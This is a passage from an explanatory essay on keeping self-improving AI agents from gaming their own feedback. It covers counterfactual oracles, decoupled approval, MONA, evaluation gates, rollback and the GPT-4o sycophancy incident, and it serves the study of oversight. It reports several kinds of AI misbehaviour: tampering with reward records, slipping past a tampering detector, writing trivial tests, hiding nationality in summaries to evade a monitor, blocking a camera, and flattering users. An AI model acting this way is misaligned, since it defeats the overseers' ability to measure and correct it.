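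Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that avoids this. By an oracle they mean an AI that can only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle would choose answers for their effect on the reader, so they rewarded only the answers that nobody reads:

1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable.
2. With a small probability, a random draw hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
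3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Write $o$ for the answer, $F$ for the real outcome, and $I_E$ for a marker that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. With a squared-error score, the reward is

$$R=-I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The best answer is then the average outcome in cases where nobody saw the answer, which is why the design is called a counterfactual oracle. In the shop, software would hide a random 5% of the forecasts, restart the service in those incidents, and check a week later whether the fault had returned. In those incidents, "yes" is right 60% of the time. The engineers read the other 95% of forecasts, and the agent does not learn from the outcomes of those incidents.

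Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 by itself therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. If it had instead been retrained on the results of its public forecasts, its forecast for that company would have settled at 10.5.

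A counterfactual forecast is useful as a warning but misleading as a public announcement. In the shop's support queue, it would show a wait of 14 minutes, which is how long customers wait when no forecast is displayed, but customers who saw it would wait only 8.4 minutes.

The design also limits what the shop can ask. To learn whether patches work, the shop needs hidden forecasts about incidents in which software applies a patch regardless of what the agent predicted. Engineers also must not ask another AI the same question after an erasure. If they acted on its answer, the hidden forecast would be about a world in which people had followed some AI's advice, and the agents could learn to influence each other's results.

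This is close to ordinary machine learning, as the title of the essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the training cases should be chosen only after the system has made its decision. Otherwise, the checkout agent could learn to be careful in the incidents used for training and careless in the rest.

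### What a 5% holdout can reveal

Statisticians have proposed a similar design for the risk scores that hospitals use to decide which patients need extra care. If the extra care works, high-risk patients do well, and a new score trained on their results will rate similar patients as low-risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping a random group of patients whose care the score does not guide, and updating the score on that group.

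Fraud detection has the same problem, because a company that blocks a suspicious payment never finds out whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes adding randomness to the live system at Stripe, a payments company, so that engineers can evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased data for the next one. One way is to let a small random share of suspicious payments through.

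Such data arrive slowly, however. If the shop has 1,000 incidents a month and withholds 5% of the forecasts, it gets 50 informative cases a month. Suppose a restart occasionally loses an order that a customer is paying for. The table shows how long it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lost order.

| Restarts that lose an order | Cases needed | At 50 cases a month | At 1,000 cases a month |
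|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 18 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 months | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 years | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 years | 2.5 years |

If a month passes without a lost order among the 50 cases, the shop can rule out only loss rates above about 6%. If it also wants to learn about patches, it has to split the 50 cases between the two remedies, which doubles the waiting times.

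This seriously limits what the agent can learn, but people can still notice the harm. The shop only has to keep the other 950 incidents out of the training signal, so engineers can read those records and forbid restarts during payment if they find lost orders.

Withheld incidents are also less separate from the rest than withheld patients are. All 1,000 incidents happen in one checkout with one database, so a patch engineers apply after reading a forecast on Monday may prevent a fault that would have appeared in Thursday's holdout. The holdout therefore shows what happens when nobody acts on one particular forecast, but not what the shop would look like if the agent had never advised anyone.

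### Asking about a different action

The checkout agent also acts, and an engineer's rating of an action can depend on what that action did to the engineer's view of the system. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, suggest asking for feedback about an action that the agent chose separately from the one it carried out. At each step:

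1. The agent draws an action from its current probabilities and carries it out.
2. It makes a fresh draw from the same probabilities and asks a supervisor to rate that action.
3. Training raises or lowers the probability of the action the supervisor rated.

The two draws will sometimes pick the same action by chance. The supervisor rates an action by its expected long-term value, so training doesn't need to add up later rewards.

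Suppose an engineer would honestly give 50 points out of 100 for fixing the slow query and 20 for muting the alert. Muting the alert quiets the dashboard, which leads the engineer to add 40 points to whatever they rate next. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, muting scores 60 and fixing scores 50, so it learns to mute. Under decoupled approval, an agent that currently picks each action half the time will have muted the alert before half the ratings of each action. Fixing then averages 70 and muting 40, which preserves the honest gap of 30 points.

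The proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ its honest rating, $c$ the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out, and $\pi(k)$ the probability of choosing $k$. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

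The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to one, so the distortion cancels.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in the same room records the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that record by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever more than 10 points from the true value.

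| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The tampering detector had caught all tampering by an earlier agent. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor did not try to detect tampering, yet the agent tampered no more often than one whose reward could not be changed by tampering.

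The proof assumes that the distortion raises all ratings equally. This fails if an action improves its own rating. For example, the checkout agent might add a page to the shop's manual that recommends muting noisy alerts, and an engineer who has read it may rate muting higher but fixing no higher. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but have not proved it.

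The experiments also made supervision easier than it would be in practice, because the supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards and gave feedback over roughly 100 million steps. Human engineers would give far fewer ratings and would have to imagine the results of repairs that nobody made. The shop could get similar protection by having engineers rate each proposal before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for their ratings.

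### Rewarding each step by a forecast

An agent can also influence its score several steps ahead. Suppose the shop asks it to write tests for the checkout and then change the code until the tests pass. If the final score also trains the test-writing step, the agent can learn to write easy tests. Each test may still be correct, so an engineer who reads them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

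Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each step is trained to maximise. Let $r_i$ be the immediate reward at step $i$, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, say how much later rewards count. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

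MONA maximises only

$$r_i+r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what actually happens. In the shop, an engineer would judge whether the tests are likely to catch real faults, and the later pass rate would never affect how the agent learns to write tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer.

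They compared the two methods on three tasks. The first was the test-writing problem, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. It earned points for valid and correct tests, but none for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests, and its code scored high on those and low on good tests it had never seen. MONA produced lower scores during training but better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the result doesn't show how often a normal coding model would learn to write trivial tests.

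In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewritten version. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model almost never triggered it. Yet that model made near-perfect decisions, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

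The third task was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to learn this trick, and the MONA agent didn't learn it. Even fairly inaccurate forecasts produced good behaviour, though with them the agent had to look a few steps ahead.

The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on real or simulated outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used that decision as the approval. The model again learned to hide hints about nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to them. The table condenses the researchers' ranking of approval methods, from safest to least safe, and applies it to the shop.

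| How the overseer forms the approval | At the shop | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the job | An engineer approves only tests they would use to finish the repair themselves | Excludes plans the engineer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | An engineer judges whether the tests will catch faults | The engineer may misjudge |
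| Asks a stronger predictor | An engineer consults a prediction market | The market may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Lets the rest of the job run and looks at the score | The team finishes the repair on a copy of the shop | The trick also works on the copy |

An engineer who has watched timeouts fall after every increase in the time limit will forecast that the next increase will help. The agent then gets approval for raising the limit, so the old feedback loop continues through the engineer's judgment. A shop that wants its overseers to learn from production could reduce this risk by correcting their forecasts with withheld incidents and with measures such as completed orders.

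*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the camera task. In the released data, an ordinarily trained neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, and one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that estimated from examples whether a move was part of honest or cheating behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

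The absence of cheating is weak evidence because the agent rarely finishes the task. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most setups only once. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might cause the cheating to return.

### Choosing between versions can restore the reward

All of these methods try to avoid rewarding the agent for its effect on later cases. A team can accidentally undo this by comparing several versions of the agent and keeping the one with the highest success rate. Suppose one version always restarts the service. The same faults keep returning, and it easily closes each repeat incident with another restart. Another version patches the code and sees fewer repeats, so a larger share of its incidents are new and difficult. At the end of the month, the restarting version has the higher success rate,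 even if neither version was rewarded for planning ahead.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this effect with deliberately simple tests. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise a learner's score but training never leads the learner to it. They asked whether changing the training procedure, but not the scoring, could reveal a hidden incentive.

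In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The learner is supposed to care only about the current round, so it should never cooperate. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now to make one's own future data more favourable. Ordinary short-sighted learners behaved as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round and never cooperating averages −0.5, so this selection favoured cooperators, and cooperation became common in large groups.

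Selection between versions wasn't the only cause. A learner that estimated the value of each move and ignored future rewards still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated when its previous cooperation had already raised the current reward, and it attributed the increase to the current move. Setting a training program to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned behavior will ignore them.

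Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner invests in one copy, the next learner there collects the benefit. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, but with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. If 20 shops used the same agent, their operator could move each version to a different shop every week. If a version left faults behind, competing versions would then get the easy repeat incidents.

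The remedy, context swapping, worked less well in a more realistic simulation and did not solve the problem. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news site where showing an article makes readers more interested in similar ones, and disappointed readers stop coming. Adding selection between versions made predictions more accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among systems more than 60% accurate, those with selection caused larger changes than equally accurate ones without it. Context swapping also requires copies that don't affect each other, which is hard to arrange if 20 shops share customers or a supplier.

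Even when these methods work, they remove a reward for influence over production but do not forbid that influence. The checkout agent may still raise the time limit because its original training suggests doing so, or because this seems to be a way to follow the instruction to reduce timeouts.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that these methods make agents worse at their jobs, because an agent trained on outcomes can find a good repair that no engineer would have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, citing AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer would have given it a low rating because it looked like a blunder to top players. Farquhar and colleagues reply that Go has a perfect score, because the rules define winning. A shop's telemetry is an imperfect measure, so when an agent finds a strange strategy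 that scores well, the engineers can't easily tell whether it is a brilliant repair or exploits a gap in the measurement.

The shop could also accept some of the risk by letting each step count the next few rewards before the overseer's forecast takes over. This usually produces a stronger agent with more opportunity to cheat. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the day, whose mistakes they considered limited and detectable, and recommended better monitoring first. They expected the trade-off to change as agents became more capable and people could no longer detect every kind of cheating.

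Another objection is that decoupled approval and MONA replace one imperfect signal, telemetry, with another, the overseer's judgement. An AI overseer is cheaper than an engineer, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models acting as judges are swayed by the order and length of answers and favour their own output. A checkout agent could therefore earn approval with long explanations. MONA doesn't prevent this, since persuading the overseer takes only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could also write code that looks up the expected answer to each test, and no training signal about later steps would discourage it.

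Judging one step is usually easier than judging a long plan, and people can go back and examine a mistaken approval. An engineer can reread a proposal to raise the time limit and see what they failed to consider. It is much harder to find out why a model trained on a year of outcomes has come to prefer long time limits. This argument is weaker for steps that take an agent several hours, so the shop would have to divide the work into pieces that an engineer can judge.

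Holdouts can also harm the cases in them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, where some women may get worse care because a useful risk score is withheld. The shop would lose orders whenever software restarted the service in a case where a patch would have been better.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that under certain conditions there is a best size for the holdout, which balances this harm against the benefit of better predictions for everyone else. With invented figures, suppose each withheld incident costs the shop 10 orders, and that training on $n$ withheld incidents leaves errors that cost $25/n$ orders in each of the other incidents. With 1,000 incidents, the total loss is

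$$10n+(1000-n)\,\frac{25}{n}.$$

The loss is smallest at $n=50$, at 975 orders. The shop would lose 2,575 orders if it withheld 10 incidents, because the forecasts would be poor, and 2,100 if it withheld 200. Without any holdout, it would also lose orders to forecasts that had learned from their own effects, but it could not count those losses.

For some decisions, even a small holdout is unacceptable. The shop shouldn't ignore a warning about stolen card numbers to find out whether it was right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its planning model, so nobody withholds a real answer. Its forecasts are only as accurate as that model. Decoupled approval also withholds nothing, but it relies on an accurate supervisor.

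None of these methods protects against false evidence. If 1% of the shop's incident records are forged, then on average 1% of the randomly withheld records will be forged too. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design explicitly depends on a scoring system that nobody can manipulate. Similarly, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that, in training generally, optimising less strongly against an unreliable reward does not make the reward reliable.

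A shop can improve its chances by using a measure that is harder to forge, such as money received from the bank, and by checking the 50 withheld cases much more carefully than it could check all 1,000. At half an hour per withheld case, this would take an engineer 25 hours a month. The checks would expose many forged reports and might also reveal something the forecasts never measured, such as customers who left at the fifth second even though the fault did not return.

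## Tests, fixed limits and rollback

One kind of check is to have an engineer examine 50 withheld incidents a month. The argument's fourth premise is that checks miss the error or find it too late. A check misses an error if it measures the wrong thing or if the agent has adapted to the cases the check uses. It finds the error too late if the agent has moved on before anybody reads the result.

### A pipeline with gates

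A gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it reaches production. Microsoft describes a whole pipeline of them in *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (November 2026), Foundry being its platform for building and running agents. A cycle starts on a schedule or when an alarm goes off:

1. Software scores live conversations. It checks whether each reply has support in what the tools returned, whether the agent followed its instructions and whether it chose the right tool. It also tracks delay and cost.
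2. When a score drops, the team looks for the cause before changing the agent. Failing tools need repair, a surge of new requests may need new tools or tests, and a changed grader can lower scores even though the agent behaves as before.
3. If changing the agent could help, the software samples recent traces, removes near-duplicates and hides private content. People then review the labels that state the right outcome for each case.
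4. An optimiser, a program that proposes and compares changes, searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions or models.
5. The chosen candidate goes to an engineer for review as a proposed code change.
6. The candidate must pass regression tests, which check that work the agent used to do well still succeeds, on held-out cases. After its release it becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

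The second step would have helped the checkout agent. Its timeouts came from a slow database, and Microsoft advises repairing a failing tool before tuning the agent that uses it.

Scoring whole conversations can also expose mistakes that error logs miss. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) describes a shop's support agent that promised a customer a full $33 refund, although the shop's policy deducted a $5 fee after two hours and the customer had waited four. The system logged no error and responded at normal speed, but other traces from the same week contained the same mistake. Microsoft's software turns such patterns into written skills. A model has to support each lesson with quotes from its source trace, and the software discards any lesson whose quotes it can't find there.

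If a team has no way to score answers, the software writes its own scoring guide. This guide pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs and misled in the other four.

Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes gaps in the pipeline. Testing a candidate runs the agent's real tools, so an optimiser testing versions of a refund agent could send real refunds before an engineer has approved anything. Teams need to give the agent read-only access or test copies of its tools. When there are few recorded failures, the software may also use the same conversations to propose a change and to test it. The software reports when it does this, and Microsoft warns developers not to read "evaluated" as "independently tested".

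There is little evidence yet on how well the whole pipeline works in production. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) advises against using the optimiser for production workloads. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) still listed it as a preview in November.

Chance variation limits how small a fault a gate can detect. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations* tests an agent for a fictional lender on 40 questions. Between identical runs, the average scores changed by at most 0.03, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the 40 questions. Richer instructions repaired four targeted faults but broke the agent's document search on two groups of questions. The average score for correct answers changed by only 0.024, within the chance variation, so a gate based only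 on that average would have missed the damage.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these checks in April 2025, when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's offline tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who try each model before release thought this one felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI trusted the good results over a few testers' unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

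| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | Early usage and feedback make the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to limit it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured the same kind of user ratings OpenAI had used to train the update.

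Testing the changes one at a time didn't help either. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

Pre-release checks missed the error, as the fourth premise predicts, but live use exposed it within two days of the full rollout. Flattery is easy to notice, and many people dislike it. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful habits in 2% of its users would have been much harder to catch through live use.

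OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It now also replays old conversations with new models, which could reveal flattery if a grader looks for it. These measures help most with problems somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI accepts that its tests won't catch everything.

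### Two days to notice, five hours to update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it had no successor ready to learn from the flattering version. If the same fault had appeared in a product that updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, and gone unnoticed for two days, users would have received about nine further updates. Each would have learned partly from conversations with a flattering predecessor.

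Faults that grow slowly are harder to notice. Suppose each update makes the model 10% more likely to flatter. A monitor that compares each version with the previous one would measure a 10% rise every time, which may look like ordinary variation. After eight updates, or 40 hours, the rate would have more than doubled. An alarm set to go off when the rate doubles would catch this only if it compared each version with a fixed one from before the drift.

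Microsoft's pipeline could allow the same kind of drift, because each released version becomes the new baseline. When the aim is to cut costs, a candidate may score below the baseline by up to a set margin. If the margin is one point, ten successive releases could each pass and together lose ten points. The pipeline also requires a minimum quality score, but this stops the decline only once quality has fallen to that minimum.

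The pipeline allows a common precaution, which is to release a version to a small share of users first. This reduces the harm done each day but delays detection if the team relies on complaints. Suppose a fault produces one complaint per 10,000 conversations, and the team investigates after 20 complaints. That takes 200,000 conversations. At 100,000 a day, a full release reaches that number in two days, while a release to 5% of users takes 40 days and exposes just as many conversations to the fault. A loop that updates every five hours would update 192 times in those 40 days.

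A more useful rule is to set the pace of learning by how long each kind of harm takes to appear. If the shop counts completed orders every evening, it could let new notes take effect once a day, after comparing that day's orders with a normal day's. Waiting is impractical for a security hole that takes a year to cause trouble, so the shop would need to check for such holes directly.

### How a reused gate wears out

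A gate becomes less reliable each time somebody uses its results to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go in machine-learning competitions where entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard.

Suppose a gate contains 10,000 yes/no cases and reports every candidate's score. Someone submits 100 candidates that answer at random. Each should score 50%, give or take about half a point. The submitter reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below 50% and then combines all 100 by majority vote. Each candidate now agrees with the gate's answer on about 50.4% of cases, and the vote adds up these tiny advantages. With $k$ candidates and $n$ cases, its score is approximately

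$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}=50\%+3.2\text{ points}.$$

The vote appears to be right about 53% of the time, but on new cases it is right 50% of the time. The luckiest of the 100 random candidates would have scored about 51.3%. With 1,000 candidates, the luckiest scores about 51.6% and the vote about 60%.

A small test set becomes unreliable much faster with reuse. If the shop tested its agent's notes on 100 replayed incidents, each with a yes/no outcome, the same method with 100 candidates would produce a score of about 79%. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because keeping changes that raise the score and reversing those that lower it is an ordinary way for a planner to search.

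Language models that edit themselves show the effect too. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of cases. With 16 reused cases, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out cases; with 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports that an agent appeared to gain 24 points when it used the same 20 cases to propose and check changes, but its results on 100 separate cases did not match that gain.

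Using fresh test cases every round doesn't fully solve the problem if most proposals are harmful. Suppose each proposed change lowers the agent's true score by half a point, and chance moves the measured difference by about two points. The gate will accept about 40% of the proposals. After 50 proposals, the agent will have made about 20 changes that each seemed to help, and its true score will have fallen by about ten points.

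There are several known remedies:

- **Reveal less.** The Ladder reports a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the submitter's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. The voting trick then gains no more than picking the luckiest random candidate would.
- **Limit the attempts.** *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that the Ladder fails if a participant can open a new account for every submission. Twenty copies of the checkout agent that each kept a separate history with the gate would have the same advantage. The Ladder's guarantee is also expensive, since an error of 0.01 requires about a million cases.
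- **Keep some cases out of every decision.** Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 cases that no selection had used. This removed the average exaggeration, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.
- **Separate the proposer from the grader.** Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, apply this rule at Google because an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the measure.

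Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn the first remedy into a guarantee. Their gate, REUSE, tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any. It then requires stronger evidence the longer the search goes on. The proposer can learn about the cases only through the history of past decisions, so the gate divides its permitted chance of error, $\alpha$, among all the histories that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets

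$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The table applies this to a gate with 10,000 cases, eight candidates per round and a 5% chance of any error in the whole run. It assumes that the old and new versions give different results on a tenth of the cases.

| Round | Changes accepted so far | Permitted error per comparison | Smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect |
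|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000000002 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | about $5\times10^{-23}$ | 3.2 points |

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 200-round searches in which a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types. With other gates, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final program scored within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

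That last figure also counts against the fourth premise. The worn gates accepted many useless changes, but the final programs were about as good as those from the strict gate. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules did not beat keeping whatever scored better. In these experiments, a worn gate mostly made progress look greater than it was. But both studies measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so a change that left accuracy unchanged and weakened a safety check could pass any of these gates.

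### Programs that used to be safe

Even an unworn gate can rely on out-of-date results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that check whether a user has permission for an action. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them cheaper to run, and a gate tested each rewrite.

A common shortcut was to look up a permission once, store the answer, and look it up again only when the user's token (the digital pass that proves access) changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule under which a user could also lose permission because the person who granted it lost theirs. The token stays the same in that case, so programs that used the shortcut kept acting without permission.

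In 48 such histories, the selection software chose which program to run from an archive of past versions and their scores. When it relied on the old scores, it kept an unsafe program through the hundredth rewrite in 22 histories, even though each of those 22 archives contained a correct program. When the researchers reran the current tests on the same archives, the software chose a program that passed them in all 48. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 6 of those 48 programs still did something unauthorised.

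The choice of which program to retest also matters. In another set of 72 histories, some designs retested only the program the model would edit next, and 22 histories still ended with an unsafe program in use. Retesting the program in use brought that number to zero on the main tests.

Many gates also lack a safe fallback. If the current program and all the proposed replacements fail, a gate that only rejects changes leaves the current program running. The researchers compared this rule with one that restores the original, correct program. In each of 14 cases where every option had failed, only rejecting changes left an unsafe program running, while restoring the original program restored safety.

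The starting point for repairs also mattered. Three models tried to repair 42 unsafe programs. After six rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failing program, compared with one when they edited the original. Stronger models depended less on the starting point.

Gates that ran every test from the start, and designs that returned to an older program only if it passed the current tests, still ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the saving if the shop uses a program only briefly.

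Zhang and colleagues started from correct programs and supplied correct tests for the new rule as soon as it took effect. Real operators often have neither. The shop might not learn that a supplier has changed how its permissions work until it finds an unauthorised refund.

### Limits outside the loop

Some protections work even if the error goes unnoticed. Operators can restrict an agent to a fixed list of actions that telemetry cannot extend. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a system for security teams, in which an AI reads alerts and responds to attacks (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*).

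The model picks an action from a list (block an address, kill a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the operators prepared) and supplies the target, but never writes the command itself. Ordinary software then checks that the target has the right format, inserts it into a prewritten command and scans the result for dangerous characters. The software also limits how many actions can run at once and how soon an action can repeat against the same target.

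This is especially useful when an attacker can write to the logs. A separate filter built from language models caught 189 of 200 log entries with planted instructions, while the model alone caught 50. The filter also raised the typical response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The 11 entries that got through could at most lead the model to choose a listed action.

The list limits the form of an action but doesn't ensure that the action is sensible. For example, the payment provider's address is valid, but blocking it would stop every sale. Deleting files and disabling users are also serious actions to permit. For the checkout agent, the shop might permit one restart an hour, one retry per request, a time limit of up to three seconds, and a request for an engineer. The agent could still learn to prefer raising the time limit, but customers would never wait ten seconds.

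The drawback is that the agent can't make a repair nobody anticipated, such as redesigning the address table, and has to propose it to an engineer instead. People will also want to lengthen the list whenever it gets in the way. If they justify each addition by the agent's own success record, the list becomes part of the learning loop.

Monitors need similar protection, because training an agent on a monitor's verdicts weakens the monitor.

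### What a rollback has to restore

OpenAI could undo its April update by restoring an earlier model. A system that also learns through notes, rules and settings needs a broader rollback. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made the model's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Restoring a model's weights leaves such memories in place.

Snowflake gives a similar warning about its own tutorial for releasing agents. The tutorial's pipeline replaces a shared definition of the company's data before it tests the new agent. If the new agent fails, the old one stays in service but uses the new definition.

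For the checkout agent, a full rollback has several parts.

| What changed | How to restore it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Load an earlier copy | Notes and settings that the newer model wrote |
| Notes and skills | Load an earlier set | Code and time limits that the agent changed because of them |
| Permissions and tests | Restore the earlier rules | Actions that the looser rules let through |
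| Training data | Remove records from the faulty versions | Other models that have already trained on them |

Restoring only one row can create a combination that nobody has tested, such as last month's model reading this week's notes. The shop can avoid this by giving the weights, notes, rules and settings a single version number and saving them together. Komma and colleagues' software does part of this. It saves each skill as a version that nobody can edit, and a developer decides whether to attach it to the agent and can return to the previous version.

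The shop also has to know how far back to go. If nine more updates followed the faulty one, restoring the previous version removes only the latest of ten bad versions. The engineers can find the faulty update by testing a version from the middle of the period, then repeating this on the half that contains the faulty update. For ten updates, this takes at most four tests, provided that they have a test that detects the fault and the fault persisted once it appeared.

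An older version isn't automatically safe. Some of Zhang and colleagues' programs had passed every earlier test but failed under the new rule, and an outdated plan helped cause AWS's outage in October 2025. So the restored version has to pass the current tests. If no version passes, the shop should pause the agent and hand its incidents to engineers.

Rolling back also discards useful lessons. OpenAI's April update, for example, was also meant to bring fresher data, and a shop that restores last week's notes may lose a correct repair it has learned since. If each note has a source record, engineers can restore the sound lessons one at a time.

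### Two legal answers

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to it. This rule does not suit software that improves with data. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

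In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and released, and assess their benefits and risks. The agency finalised the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a change outside an approved plan may need a new application.

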